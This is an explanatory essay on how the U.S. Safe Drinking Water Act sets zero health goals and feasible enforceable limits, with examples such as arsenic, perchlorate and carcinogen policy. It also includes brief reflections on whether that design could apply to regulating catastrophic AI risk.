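# Zero health goals and feasible limits in the Safe Drinking Water Act, and whether the design suits catastrophic AI risk

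## The Safe Drinking Water Act's unenforceable goals and enforceable limits

The Safe Drinking Water Act is the main federal law on the safety of tap water in the United States. Congress passed it in 1974 and rewrote its rules for setting standards in 1986 and 1996. Under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued rules for more than 90 contaminants, including bacteria, metals, pesticides, industrial solvents and radioactive elements. For most of them, EPA publishes both a health goal, formally the maximum contaminant level goal, which water suppliers don't have to meet, and an enforceable limit, the maximum contaminant level, which is the highest concentration a supplier may legally deliver. For most substances that cause cancer, EPA sets the goal at zero and the limit above zero.

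### Who must comply, and what follows a violation

The rules bind public water systems, whether publicly or privately owned. The U.S. Code's *Safety of Public Water Systems* (2017) defines these as systems that deliver drinking water through pipes or similar conduits to at least 15 connections, or that regularly serve at least 25 people. The rules don't cover a household with its own well.

*Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (Humphreys, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, counted 144,653 public water systems in federal data from October 2020. About 49,600 of them are community systems, which supply residents year-round and reach more than 312 million people. The rest are places with their own supply, such as schools, factories, campgrounds and petrol stations. More than half of the community systems serve 500 people or fewer, and together they reach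 about 1.5% of the people served. Roughly 9% of community systems have more than 10,000 customers, and these serve 83% of the people. A treatment plant that costs each customer in a big city very little can therefore be ruinously expensive for a village.

EPA writes the rules and the states do most of the enforcing. According to legal publisher ELR's outline of the statute, *Safe Drinking Water Act*, a state takes on this role, known as primacy, once EPA finds that the state's rules are at least as strict as the federal ones, that it can enforce them and keep proper records, and that it has an emergency plan. Humphreys found that 49 states, the territories and the Navajo Nation had primacy. EPA enforces the Act directly in Wyoming, in the District of Columbia and for the other tribes.

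Suppliers test their own water at the plant, in the distribution pipes and at customers' taps. When a test shows a contaminant above the enforceable limit, the supplier must tell all its users through newspapers, radio and the post, and must treat the water to reduce it, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in *Safe Drinking Water Amendments Act of 1995* (1995). EPA or the state may impose civil penalties on a supplier that fails to test, treat or notify. If a state with primacy has not started enforcement action within 30 days of EPA notifying it of a violation, EPA must issue a compliance order or go to court itself. Judges can grant injunctions as well as penalties, and any person may sue a violator or the head of EPA. A result above the health goal but below the limit does not trigger the notice and treatment requirements or any enforcement.

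### Why Congress separated the two numbers

*National drinking water regulations*, section 300g-1 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out the design in two sentences. EPA must set the goal at the level at which "no known or anticipated adverse effects on the ...", with an adequate margin of safety. It must then set the limit "as close to the maximum contaminant level goal as is feasible". Feasible means, roughly, achievable with the best treatment available in the field, taking cost into consideration. Because EPA considers cost and technology only when setting the limit, some goals are lower than water systems can reach, as the agency acknowledges.

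When measuring a contaminant is not technically or economically feasible, EPA may replace the numeric limit with a treatment technique, an equally enforceable procedure that the supplier must carry out. The usual example is filtering and disinfecting river water to remove viruses and parasites.

The original bill separated health goals from enforceable limits. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, in *Safe Drinking Water Act* (1974), described "health goals (recommended maximum contaminant levels)", which EPA would establish after a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The binding regulations were to protect health "to the maximum extent feasible".

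The committee's account of the country's water partly explains this. Federal standards at the time covered only water for interstate carriers, and the government could enforce them only against contaminants that spread communicable disease. A federal survey of 969 systems, finished in 1970, had found that 36% of 2,600 tap samples exceeded at least one bacterial or chemical limit in those standards. Many towns were not using treatment they could reasonably have obtained, and a binding national rule could correct that. But the committee also found that for some contaminants adequate treatment did not exist or cost too much for general use. In those cases, a rule demanding perfectly safe water would only have put suppliers in breach of a duty they could not meet.

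The difficulty is clearest with carcinogens. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works explained in 1995 that federal health policy since the 1950s had rested on the principle that any exposure to a carcinogen may start a tumour, so EPA had always set the goal for these substances at zero. Zero is not practical as a legal limit, because treatment leaves traces behind and instruments cannot detect the smallest of them. If EPA could set only one number, it would have to choose between a limit that nobody could meet and a health goal weakened to match the available equipment. Setting the goal and the limit separately lets EPA publish the health finding unchanged and lets anyone see how far the legal limit falls short of it.

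### Units, safe doses and five examples

EPA lists most concentrations in milligrams per litre, which in water is equivalent to parts per million. One part per billion (ppb) is a thousandth of a part per million, or about a microgram per litre. One part per trillion (ppt) is a thousandth of a ppb, or about a nanogram per litre.

The route to a health goal depends on the contaminant. For microbes, EPA chooses zero, since swallowing a single organism may make someone ill. For a chemical that may cause cancer it chooses zero if it considers no dose safe. Where it can identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, it sets the goal at that level, above zero. For chemicals that do other kinds of harm it begins with a reference dose, an estimate of how much a person can take in every day for a lifetime without expected ill effects, and turns that into a concentration:

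health goal = (reference dose × body weight ÷ daily water intake) × share of total exposure that comes from drinking water

EPA builds the margin of safety into the reference dose by dividing the figure from a toxicity or population study by uncertainty factors. When nobody knows what share of exposure comes from water, EPA assumes 20%. For an imaginary chemical with a reference dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the dose for a 70-kilogram adult is 0.7 milligrams a day. If that adult drinks two litres of water a day, this works out to 0.35 milligrams per litre, and 20% of that gives a goal of 0.07 milligrams per litre, or 70 ppb.

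These five entries come from EPA's current list, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, last updated on 31 August 2026. PFOA is perfluorooctanoic acid, one of the persistent synthetic chemicals known as PFAS.

| Contaminant | Main sources in drinking water | Health goal | Enforceable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Factories, gas storage tanks, landfills | Zero | 5 ppb |
| Arsenic | Natural deposits, runoff from orchards and electronics waste | Zero | 10 ppb |
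| PFOA | Chemical plants, consumer products, firefighting | Zero | 4 ppt |
| Nitrate (measured as nitrogen) | Fertiliser, septic tanks, sewage | 10 parts per million | 10 parts per million |
| Lead | Corroding household plumbing | Zero | None: a treatment technique applies |

Nitrate can kill infants under six months old who drink too much of it, but EPA recognises a level at which it expects no harm. Water systems can reach that level, so the goal and the limit are the same. This is usual for substances that do not cause cancer, though the current list has exceptions such as thallium, a toxic metal with a goal of 0.5 ppb and a limit of 2 ppb.

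When a chemical's goal is zero, its limit is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Benzene and six other industrial chemicals with goals of zero, including carbon tetrachloride and the dry-cleaning solvent tetrachloroethylene, all have a limit of 5 ppb. The seven are unlikely to be equally toxic. They probably share a limit because, as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works wrote, limits for carcinogens follow what the best treatment can remove and what laboratories can measure.

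Lead has no numeric limit because most of it enters the water after the water leaves the plant. EPA instead requires suppliers to make their water less corrosive. They must take further steps if more than 10% of tap samples exceed an "action level", now 15 ppb and due to fall to 10 ppb on 1 November 2027. The action level does not limit how much lead may come out of any one tap.

### From recommended levels to cost-benefit analysis

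In 1974 Congress told EPA to start with interim limits based on the Public Health Service's 1962 standards, and then to revise them to come as close as was feasible to the National Academy of Sciences' recommended levels. Congress left any further contaminants to EPA's discretion, and by 1985, as Humphreys recounts, EPA had added few. The 1986 amendments turned the recommended levels into today's goals and required rules for 83 contaminants within three years and for another 25 every three years after that. EPA issued or revised rules for more than 80 contaminants in an effort to keep up, but the schedule was not based on which hazards were worst. In 1993 *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that EPA had studied for years but never regulated, contaminated Milwaukee's water supply, made some 400,000 people ill and killed more than 100. The Senate committee blamed the 1986 schedule for drawing EPA's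 effort away from the most serious risks. In 1996 Congress abolished the quota and let EPA choose what to regulate if it first made findings about harm, occurrence and the likely benefit to health. Congress also required EPA to publish an analysis of costs and benefits with each proposed limit, and allowed it to set a looser limit when the benefits of the feasible one would not justify the costs.

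### Arsenic from selection to review

Arsenic has been through every stage of the process as it has stood since 1996.

1. EPA normally selects contaminants itself. Every five years it publishes a list of candidates and decides, for at least five of them, whether to regulate, a decision known as a regulatory determination. PFOA came in by this route in March 2021. For arsenic, which already had a limit of 50 ppb, Congress took the decision out of EPA's hands: the 1996 amendments ordered a new rule by 1 January 2001.

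2. EPA then sets the health goal, which it must publish together with the rule. For arsenic, which damages the skin and the circulation and may cause cancer, the goal is zero.

3. Next comes the feasible limit. EPA judges what is affordable by the finances of large systems, because Congress meant the limits to be within reach of the suppliers that serve most of the population. On that basis EPA found 3 ppb feasible for arsenic.

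4. The cost test follows. EPA has to compare the costs and benefits of the feasible limit with those of the alternatives. For arsenic it decided that 3 ppb would cost more than the benefits justified, since most of the expense would fall on small systems that pump groundwater with natural arsenic in it. It used its new power and settled on 10 ppb. As of January 2022, according to Humphreys, uranium was the only other contaminant for which EPA had done this.

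5. A rule normally takes effect three years after EPA issues it, and EPA may add up to two years if suppliers need the time for construction. A state can do the same for an individual system. EPA published the arsenic rule in January 2001, and its list dates the 10 ppb limit from 23 January 2006, the full five years. PFOA may take longer. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a timeline of the regulation, gives 2029 as the deadline in the 2024 rule. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the limit and let systems request two more years, to 2031. Public comment closed on 20 July 2026.

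6. At least every six years EPA must review each rule and revise it where appropriate, and any revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. The first three reviews led EPA to choose other rules for revision, mostly on microbes and disinfection by-products. The fourth, which EPA announced in July 2024, produced no further candidates, according to *Six-Year Review 4 of Drinking Water Standards*. The arsenic limit is still 10 ppb.

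A supplier may therefore deliver water with more than three times the arsenic level that EPA once judged feasible, while the official goal remains zero. The current limit, which suppliers have had to meet since 2006, is 80% lower than the old limit of 50 ppb, though someone who cares mainly about the goal will still call it a failure.

Catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable harm, raises a similar difficulty. Zero risk is the obvious goal, but no developer can guarantee it. Could a law set zero as a nonbinding goal and separately require developers to use the most protective safeguards that are practicable and demonstrably work? Drinking water regulators can usually measure the hazard in a laboratory, and they can check a treatment in the field before they call it feasible. The harder question is how much of the design would still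 work for a regulator who could do neither.

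## How contaminants are chosen for regulation

Congress has tried two ways of deciding which contaminants EPA must regulate. In 1986 it ordered EPA to regulate a set list of contaminants by fixed dates. Since 1996 it has let EPA choose, subject to three findings and a five-year timetable. EPA missed the final deadline for most of the 1986 list, but the rules it issued between 1987 and 1992 cover roughly two-thirds of the contaminants regulated in 2021. In the thirty years since 1996, the regular selection process has led to limits on two chemicals, and suppliers don't yet have to meet either limit.

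### The 1986 list

Under the 1974 act, EPA issued interim limits for 22 contaminants in 1975 and 1976. In 1979 it added the trihalomethanes, a group of chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in water. EPA had added no others by the time Congress grew impatient with its progress.

The 1986 schedule, which is still in the U.S. Code, takes its 83 contaminants from two notices that EPA published in 1982 and 1983 about contaminants it might regulate. Congress required EPA to regulate at least nine of them by June 1987, at least 40 by June 1988 and the rest by June 1989. EPA could replace up to seven with other contaminants if it judged that regulating those would do more for public health, but each replacement had to meet the original deadline. After that, EPA had to regulate 25 more contaminants every three years, with no end date. Humphreys notes an acknowledgement in the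 Senate debate that legislatures don't normally set schedules for individual contaminants.

Humphreys's timeline shows how far EPA got.

| Date | Rule | Newly regulated contaminants | Total regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | First group of chemicals | 8 | 31 |
| June 1989 | Treatment of surface water | 4 | 35 |
| January and July 1991 | Second group, mostly chemicals | 27 | 61 |
| June 1991 | Lead and copper | 1 | 62 |
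| July 1992 | Third group of chemicals | 22 | 84 |

EPA also revised a number of older limits and deleted one. By the final deadline in June 1989, it had brought only 12 new contaminants under regulation. It needed another three years to regulate most of the list, and it never kept up with the quota. After July 1992, it regulated no new contaminants until December 1998, and by then Congress had abolished the quota. Still, the number of regulated contaminants rose from 23 to 84 in about six years, far faster than in any other period.

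Water utilities, state regulators and EPA itself objected that the schedule was a heavy burden and ignored which contaminants posed the greatest risk. The House Committee on Commerce agreed in 1996 that small systems in particular were paying more without a matching gain in health. The seven substitutions might have answered the complaint about priorities, but they covered fewer than one in ten of the listed contaminants. Critics could also point to the 1993 Milwaukee outbreak, in which an unregulated parasite did more harm than anyone could attribute to most of the chemicals on the list.

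That criticism is fair when applied to this particular list, which had come from notices three or four years old, and to a quota that required regulating 25 more contaminants whether or not that many warranted it. It doesn't show that Congress would have been wrong to order standards for hazards that were already well understood.

### Three findings and no quota

The 1996 amendments replaced the quota with a test. EPA must regulate a contaminant if its head, the Administrator, finds that:

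1. the contaminant may harm people's health;
2. it occurs in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to be a public health concern, or there is a substantial likelihood that it will; and
3. "in the sole judgment of the Administrator", regulating it offers a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk to the people those systems serve.

When EPA chooses candidates for the list it publishes every five years, it must give priority to the contaminants of greatest public health concern, with attention to groups such as infants, pregnant women and the elderly. In each round it must make decisions on at least five contaminants, but it can meet this requirement without deciding to regulate any of them.

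Courts can review only some of these choices. Nobody can sue over which contaminants EPA puts on the candidate list. A decision not to regulate can be challenged, though the words "sole judgment" probably make the third finding hard to attack. Once EPA decides to regulate, it has 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it, with a possible nine-month extension. For an urgent threat to public health, EPA can issue an interim rule before doing the usual cost-benefit analysis, after consulting the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

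EPA's *Announcement of Final Regulatory Determinations for Contaminants* (2026), published in March, covers the most recent round of decisions and shows how the test works in practice. The agency started with the 81 entries on its fifth candidate list and removed those that clearly lacked enough data on health effects or occurrence, which left 35. A closer review of the data left 14. EPA compared these with the three statutory criteria and reached decisions on nine, all against regulation.

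For this comparison EPA uses a health reference level, a screening concentration that it calculates before any full assessment. For a carcinogen, it is the concentration that would add a one-in-a-million risk of cancer over a lifetime of drinking the water. All nine contaminants can harm health, but monitoring hardly ever found them above their reference levels. Microcystins, toxins that some algae-like bacteria produce, exceeded their level most often, at least once in 0.2% of water systems, which served 0.06% of the people covered. The insecticide permethrin never exceeded its level. Two commenters urged EPA to regulate all nine because each could cause harm. EPA replied that potential harm is only one of the three criteria, and the statute's wording plainly supports that reply.

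Those nine refusals are easy to defend. The 67 candidates that dropped out earlier are a bigger problem, because many did so for lack of information. EPA won't make a decision without a peer-reviewed risk assessment and nationally representative data on how often a contaminant occurs in drinking water. Most of the occurrence data comes from a national monitoring programme, which the Act limits to 30 unregulated contaminants every five years. The rounds that EPA used for its 2026 decisions covered every water system with more than 10,000 customers and a sample of 800 smaller ones. EPA can't add a contaminant to the programme unless laboratories have a validated method for measuring it and enough capacity to run the tests. EPA therefore has no occurrence data on contaminants that laboratories can't yet measure, and doesn't decide whether to regulate them.

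Missing data has been a problem from the start. EPA thought it had enough information on 20 of the contaminants on its first candidate list, in 1998, but then discovered that it didn't have enough on 12 of them. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the lack of data had held up EPA's progress.

A law on catastrophic AI risk would face the same problem at the second finding. Under the Act, a "substantial likelihood" that a contaminant will occur is enough, so EPA doesn't have to wait until people are exposed. In practice, though, EPA still relies heavily on measurements from thousands of water systems. No regulator could collect comparable data on a catastrophe that has never happened. If a law copied EPA's practice along with the statute's wording, regulators would probably never select the hazard it was meant to address.

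### Thirty-nine refusals and three decisions to regulate

EPA has completed five rounds of decisions since 1996.

| Round | Year | Decisions to regulate | Decisions not to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2003 | 0 | 9 |
| Second | 2008 | 0 | 11 |
| Third | 2016 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2021 | 2 (PFOA and PFOS) | 6 |
| Fifth | 2026 | 0 | 9 |

EPA separately decided in 2011 to regulate perchlorate, which brings the total to three decisions to regulate and 39 not to. It also proposed regulating strontium, a metal, in 2014. Two years later it postponed the final decision so that it could study how much strontium people take in from other sources, and it still has not decided.

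PEER's *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) counts 209 different chemicals and chemical groups on the six candidate lists published since 1998, including the latest draft. PEER (Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility) is an advocacy group strongly critical of EPA's record. Two of the 209, PFOA and its close relative PFOS, have reached a final rule. Of the rest, 29 have appeared on at least four lists and three on all six.

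Before 2024, no new contaminant had gained a standard through the five-yearly rounds. The PFAS rule that year set limits for PFOA and PFOS, and for four other PFAS that had not come through those rounds.

EPA continued to make rules after 1996. Humphreys's timeline shows 11 newly regulated contaminants between 1998 and 2006, which raised the total from 83 to 94, and EPA also tightened several existing rules. It did all of this under other powers in the Act. Seven of the 11 came from two rules of December 1998, on disinfectants and on surface water, which the 1996 amendments had ordered EPA to issue on a set schedule. Much of the new regulation therefore still came from direct orders, even though Congress had given up the quota. Once the orders ran out, EPA regulated no new contaminants between November 2006 and the PFAS limits of 2024.

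EPA has begun the next round with the draft *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 6* (2026), published in April. The agency gathered data on 25,305 chemicals, more than for any previous list, and narrowed them to 274 by scoring their health effects and occurrence. It then removed several kinds of chemical, including 25 cancelled pesticides that break down quickly, and its scientists reviewed the remaining 213 one at a time. The draft lists 75 individual chemicals, nine microbes and four groups: disinfection by-products, microplastics, PFAS and pharmaceuticals.

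EPA's reviewers had also recommended 12 chemicals that the agency had previously refused to regulate. EPA kept three and dropped the other nine because no new information suggested a greater danger. A refusal is therefore not permanent, but reconsideration can take a long time. EPA turned down 2,6-dinitrotoluene in 2008, and the chemical returned eighteen years later.

Listing a contaminant places no duty on water suppliers, and listing a group doesn't commit EPA to a decision on the whole group. EPA expected to sign the final list by 17 November 2026.

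Microplastics attracted most of the attention, and EPA called their inclusion on the candidate list a "historic action". In PEER's *EPA's "Historic Action" to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026), Kyla Bennett, a former EPA scientist and lawyer, described the list as "a regulatory road to nowhere". That goes a little too far, since PFOA and PFOS did move from candidate listing to regulation. The scepticism about microplastics has better support. Several states had asked EPA to include them in its next national monitoring programme, but *EPA punts on microplastics in tap water monitoring rule* (Willson, 2026) reported that the agency left them out of its June proposal. Unless that changes or the data come from elsewhere, EPA will make its next round of decisions without the national data it normally insists on.

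### Perchlorate

Perchlorate is a chemical in solid rocket fuel, munitions, fireworks and flares, and also forms naturally in dry regions. It interferes with the thyroid gland's uptake of iodide. In a pregnant woman, this can lower the thyroid hormones that the child's brain needs to develop. EPA put perchlorate on its first candidate list in 1998 and has until 21 May 2027 to sign a final rule.

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026), the current proposal, recounts how the agency decided to regulate perchlorate. In 2008 EPA was inclined not to, because very few water systems had enough perchlorate to exceed the dose the National Research Council had recommended as safe for pregnant women and their fetuses. In 2009 it asked for comment on alternative calculations for infants and young children, which gave much lower levels of concern. On that basis it issued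 a final decision to regulate in February 2011. The Act then required a proposed rule by February 2013 and a final one by August 2014.

EPA missed both dates. It had been working from the dose at which perchlorate starts to block iodide, an early biological change that is not itself an injury. Its Science Advisory Board had told it to use a model that also estimated the resulting harm to the children of exposed women. EPA built one and put it through two peer reviews. In 2016, with the model still unfinished, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over the missed deadlines. The settlement required a final rule by December 2019, which the parties later moved to June 2020.

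EPA proposed a rule in 2019, but in the same document it asked whether it should instead withdraw its 2011 decision to regulate. The new model and newer monitoring data suggested that few systems had levels high enough to cause concern. EPA withdrew the decision in 2020 and reported that many of the systems with more than 18 ppb had already taken steps to reduce their levels.

NRDC challenged the withdrawal, and in *NRDC v. Regan* (2023) the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, struck down the withdrawal. The majority relied on the wording of the Act, under which EPA "shall" issue a standard once it has decided to regulate a contaminant. EPA therefore "lacks authority to withdraw that determination", Senior Judge David Sentelle wrote, as quoted by E&E News. According to Courthouse News, he also pointed to the anti-backsliding clause, which requires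 revised standards to at least maintain existing protection. The third judge, Florence Pan, agreed only with the result. *D.C. Circuit Requires EPA to Regulate Perchlorate Levels* (2023), by the law firm Downey Brand, explains that her concurring opinion would have rejected the withdrawal as arbitrary and capricious. That narrower ground would presumably have let EPA withdraw other decisions to regulate if it gave better reasons.

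EPA's understanding of the science had changed, and requiring it to regulate based on a superseded estimate looks wasteful. But the agency withdrew nearly six years after the final rule was due. If it could escape a deadline by missing it for long enough and then reconsidering, the deadline would do little to constrain it.

The result is a proposed rule that EPA openly argues against. EPA published it on 6 January 2026, proposing a health goal of 20 ppb and asking for comment on possible limits of 20, 40 and 80 ppb. It derived the goal from a reference dose of one microgram per kilogram of body weight a day. That dose is meant to prevent an average loss of one IQ point among the children most at risk, those whose mothers were short of iodine and had low thyroid hormone early in pregnancy.

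EPA considers all three limits feasible. It estimates their yearly costs and benefits, in 2023 dollars, at two discount rates. Benefits far in the future count for less at the higher rate.

| Possible limit | Cost (3% / 7% rate) | Benefit (3% / 7% rate) | Net result (3% / 7% rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ppb | $16.1m / $18.9m | $8.3m / $1.6m | −$7.8m / −$17.3m |
| 40 ppb | $11.2m / $13.7m | $6.8m / $1.3m | −$4.4m / −$12.4m |
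| 80 ppb | $8.6m / $10.9m | $5.3m / $1.0m | −$3.3m / −$9.9m |

Costs exceed benefits in every case, and the Administrator concluded that no possible limit would justify its cost. A limit four times as loose saves only about half the money. Much of the expense comes from testing, because about 66,000 water systems would have to monitor for perchlorate, though EPA expects the vast majority to find no problem. The sums are small for a federal rule. The strictest option would cost an average of less than $300 per system a year, though the few systems that need treatment would pay far more. The estimated benefits depend heavily on the discount rate, and EPA says it left out some benefits and costs that it couldn't put a dollar value on.

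The finding also puts EPA in an odd legal position. The cost-benefit override permits a limit looser than the feasible one only if the benefits at that level justify the costs, and EPA has just said that no such level exists.

Outside EPA, opinions on the right limit for perchlorate differ widely. The Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Calls on EPA to Withdraw Proposed Perchlorate Standards* (2026) warned of the effect on small water systems. One speaker at a February hearing argued that even 80 ppb was below any level that had shown no effect in controlled human studies (EPA, *Perchlorate public hearing meeting summary*, 2026). Massachusetts and California, however, had already adopted limits of 2 and 6 ppb (Holland & Knight, 2023), which are much stricter than the federal proposal. The American Water Works Association, the utilities' trade body, agreed with EPA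 in Water Finance & Management that very few systems were likely to exceed the proposed limits.

*NRDC v. Regan* may also make EPA more reluctant to start regulating a contaminant. The agency could previously decide to regulate on preliminary evidence and change its mind during the detailed work, but that decision is now binding. In its March 2026 announcement, EPA said that it was considering early studies of benefits and treatment feasibility for some contaminants before deciding whether to regulate them, and several commenters supported the idea. Those studies would bear on the third finding, which is left to the Administrator's judgment. In effect, EPA would apply part of the economic test before agreeing to write a rule.

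So a ruling that forced EPA to regulate one chemical could lead it to regulate fewer in the future. It is too early to say whether that has happened. All of EPA's determinations in the fifth round were negative, but so were all those in the first three rounds, which came before the ruling.

### Orders from Congress and EPA's own judgment

The main argument for having Congress choose contaminants is EPA's record. By July 2020, EPA had not issued a single standard through the 1996 selection process. At a House hearing that month, committee chairman Frank Pallone said the process "simply, does not work", and subcommittee chairman Paul Tonko complained that differing state rules were filling the gap and undermining public confidence in tap water. An order from Congress also removes an agency's easiest way to avoid a difficult decision, continued study.

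Republicans on the committee answered that the number of standards is a poor measure of safety. John Shimkus warned that a push for more rules would send EPA back to regulating low-priority contaminants to fill a quota, as it had after 1986. Greg Walden worried about communities paying for rules that brought them little protection. State officials, who do most of the enforcement, doubted that they had enough staff for existing rules. The monitoring figures give these objections some support. If a contaminant exceeds its reference level in 0.2 percent of systems, a national rule makes thousands of suppliers test for something they don't have. The 1986 list had probably also covered many of the common hazards, in which case a lower rate of new standards was to be expected.

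That defence works for the contaminants EPA has examined and declined to regulate. It is much weaker for those EPA has never examined properly, which make up most of every candidate list. A low count of new standards could mean that tap water is mostly safe or that EPA lacks data, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. More money for toxicology and a higher limit on how many contaminants can be monitored might do more to address this than a quota or a stricter duty to decide.

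Congress could also choose individual hazards and leave the rest to EPA. It tried this in 1996, when it gave EPA instructions on arsenic, sulfate and radon outside the new selection process. EPA issued the arsenic rule in January 2001, within weeks of its deadline. Congress told EPA to consider regulating sulfate, and EPA decided in 2003 that no rule was needed. Congress ordered EPA to regulate radon, a radioactive gas that enters groundwater from rock and soil, but in December 2021, more than 25 years later, Humphreys's timeline of completed rules still had no entry for it.

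## Why the health goal for a carcinogen is usually zero

The Act's instructions for setting a health goal don't mention zero, so EPA infers it from two legal requirements and a scientific premise. The Act requires a goal at which no harm is anticipated and which allows an adequate margin of safety. The scientific premise is that nobody knows of a safe dose for most carcinogens. If any dose might cause a cancer, EPA has to anticipate some harm at every level above zero. A higher goal can't provide a margin of safety either, because a regulator creates that margin by setting the goal some distance below a safe dose, and none is known.

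In its July 1974 report on the original bill, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce wrote that if a contaminant has no safe threshold, the goal "should be set at the zero level". It also expected EPA to act on harm that the agency could reasonably anticipate, "even though not proved to exist". EPA quoted both passages in the Federal Register (1991) when it defended its zero goals against industry critics. The committee left it to EPA to decide which contaminants lack a safe threshold.

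### The no-threshold assumption

An ordinary poison does no harm below a certain dose, because the body can tolerate small amounts or break them down. Cancer may begin with damage to the DNA of a single cell, so EPA assumes that even a tiny dose of a carcinogen adds a tiny chance of a tumour. In its simplest form the assumption is a straight line through the origin:

risk = slope × dose

The slope is the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each unit of daily dose. Researchers usually estimate it from animals that received far larger doses than anyone gets from tap water.

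In 1987 EPA made the calculation both ways for para-dichlorobenzene, an ingredient of mothballs. For the threshold version, the agency started with a dose that had shown no effect in animals, 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, given five days a week. Averaging that dose over seven days and dividing by an uncertainty factor of 1,000 gives a reference dose of about 0.107 milligrams per kilogram a day. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day and gets 20% of their exposure from water, this is equivalent to 0.75 milligrams per litre. EPA divided by another ten because the chemical might cause cancer, which gave a goal of 0.075 milligrams per litre, or 75 ppb.

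For the no-threshold version, EPA used a draft slope of about 0.02 per milligram per kilogram a day. The same adult, drinking water with 75 ppb in it, would face this risk:

dose = 0.075 × 2 ÷ 70 = 0.0021 milligrams per kilogram a day

risk = 0.02 × 0.0021 = 0.00004, or about 4 in 100,000 over a lifetime

That is an upper estimate, and the true risk may be much lower. Reducing the concentration to 7.5 ppb lowers the estimate to 4 in a million. The estimate keeps falling in proportion to the concentration and reaches zero only when the concentration is zero.

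The choice of calculation can therefore change both the goal and the limit substantially. In April 1987, EPA proposed a goal of zero and a limit of 5 ppb for para-dichlorobenzene, after a government study found kidney tumours in male rats and liver tumours in mice. By July it had decided that the evidence was too weak to justify a goal of zero. The rat tumours seemed to involve a protein that researchers had not detected in humans, and the chemical did not appear to damage genes. EPA set both the goal and the limit at 75 ppb, fifteen times the limit it had proposed.

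EPA adopted the no-threshold assumption as a policy because nobody could demonstrate a threshold, which is different from showing that none exists. In the same 1987 rule, the agency said that a goal of zero does not imply that people would necessarily be harmed at a level slightly above it.

### Eight chemicals in 1985

EPA first applied this reasoning in November 1985, in a rule on eight volatile organic chemicals, many of them solvents. It had never before set a health goal for a carcinogen under the Act, as Judge Mikva noted in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The agency considered three options for the carcinogens:

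1. zero;
2. the lowest concentration that laboratories could detect; or
3. a concentration at which the calculated lifetime risk was negligible.

EPA chose zero because it believed any higher goal would allow some anticipated harm. A goal set at the detection limit would also have changed whenever instruments improved, for reasons unrelated to health. A goal set at a negligible level of risk would have reflected how dangerous each chemical was, but EPA would have had to decide how many cancer cases were few enough to treat as none.

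The table gives the goals and the limits as they stood after the 1987 rule.

| Chemical | Evidence that it causes cancer in humans | Health goal | Enforceable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Known | Zero | 5 ppb |
| Vinyl chloride | Known | Zero | 2 ppb |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Probable | Zero | 5 ppb |
| 1,2-Dichloroethane | Probable | Zero | 5 ppb |
| Trichloroethylene | Probable | Zero | 5 ppb |
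| Vinylidene chloride | Possible | 7 ppb | 7 ppb |
| para-Dichlorobenzene | Possible | 75 ppb | 75 ppb |
| 1,1,1-Trichloroethane | Inadequate or none | 200 ppb | 200 ppb |

Vinylidene chloride was the hard case because at least a dozen long-term animal studies had found no sign that it caused cancer, while two others had suggested that it might. Both of those two had flaws that made them a poor guide to the effect on people. EPA based the goal on the chemical's damage to the liver and kidneys, then divided by ten to allow for the possibility of cancer, which lowered the goal from 70 ppb to 7 ppb.

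### Evidence groups and drinking water categories

EPA first put each chemical in a group from A to E, under an agency-wide scheme, according to the evidence that it causes cancer. It then assigned the chemical to one of three categories used only for drinking water, and that category determined how EPA set the health goal.

| Group | Evidence | Usual category | Health goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sufficient evidence from studies of people | I | Zero |
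| B1 | Limited evidence from studies of people | I | Zero |
| B2 | Sufficient evidence in animals, inadequate data on people | I | Zero |
| C | Limited evidence in animals, no data on people | II | From the reference dose, with an extra safety factor of up to 10 |
| D | Too little evidence to classify | III | From the reference dose |
| E | No sign of cancer in adequate studies | III | From the reference dose |

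If EPA lacked the data for a reference dose for a Category II contaminant, it could instead set the health goal at a level with a calculated cancer risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

The category depends on what happens when people swallow the substance, so it does not always match the group. Asbestos causes cancer when inhaled, but EPA found only limited evidence that it does so through drinking water, so it put asbestos in Category II and set a goal of 7 million fibres per litre. EPA was still deciding whether tetrachloroethylene belonged in Group B2 or Group C when a court-approved deadline forced it to finish the rule. It chose Category I and a goal of zero. Had it judged the evidence weaker, it would have set the goal at 10 ppb.

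EPA groups chemicals by how sure it is that they cause cancer, regardless of how many cancers they cause. A weak carcinogen with strong evidence behind it therefore gets a health goal of zero, while a potentially powerful one doesn't if the evidence is poor.

A law on catastrophic AI risk couldn't simply borrow this derivation. EPA assumes a chemical has no safe dose only when it has strong evidence that the chemical causes cancer at some dose. With no past catastrophe to study, a regulator applying EPA's categories would probably set a goal above zero. Legislators who wanted a goal of zero would have to adopt it as a policy choice.

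### Challenges in court

Trade associations for chemical and oil companies sued over the five zero goals in the 1985 rule, and the environmental group NRDC sued because the rule did not set a zero goal for vinylidene chloride. EPA won on every point.

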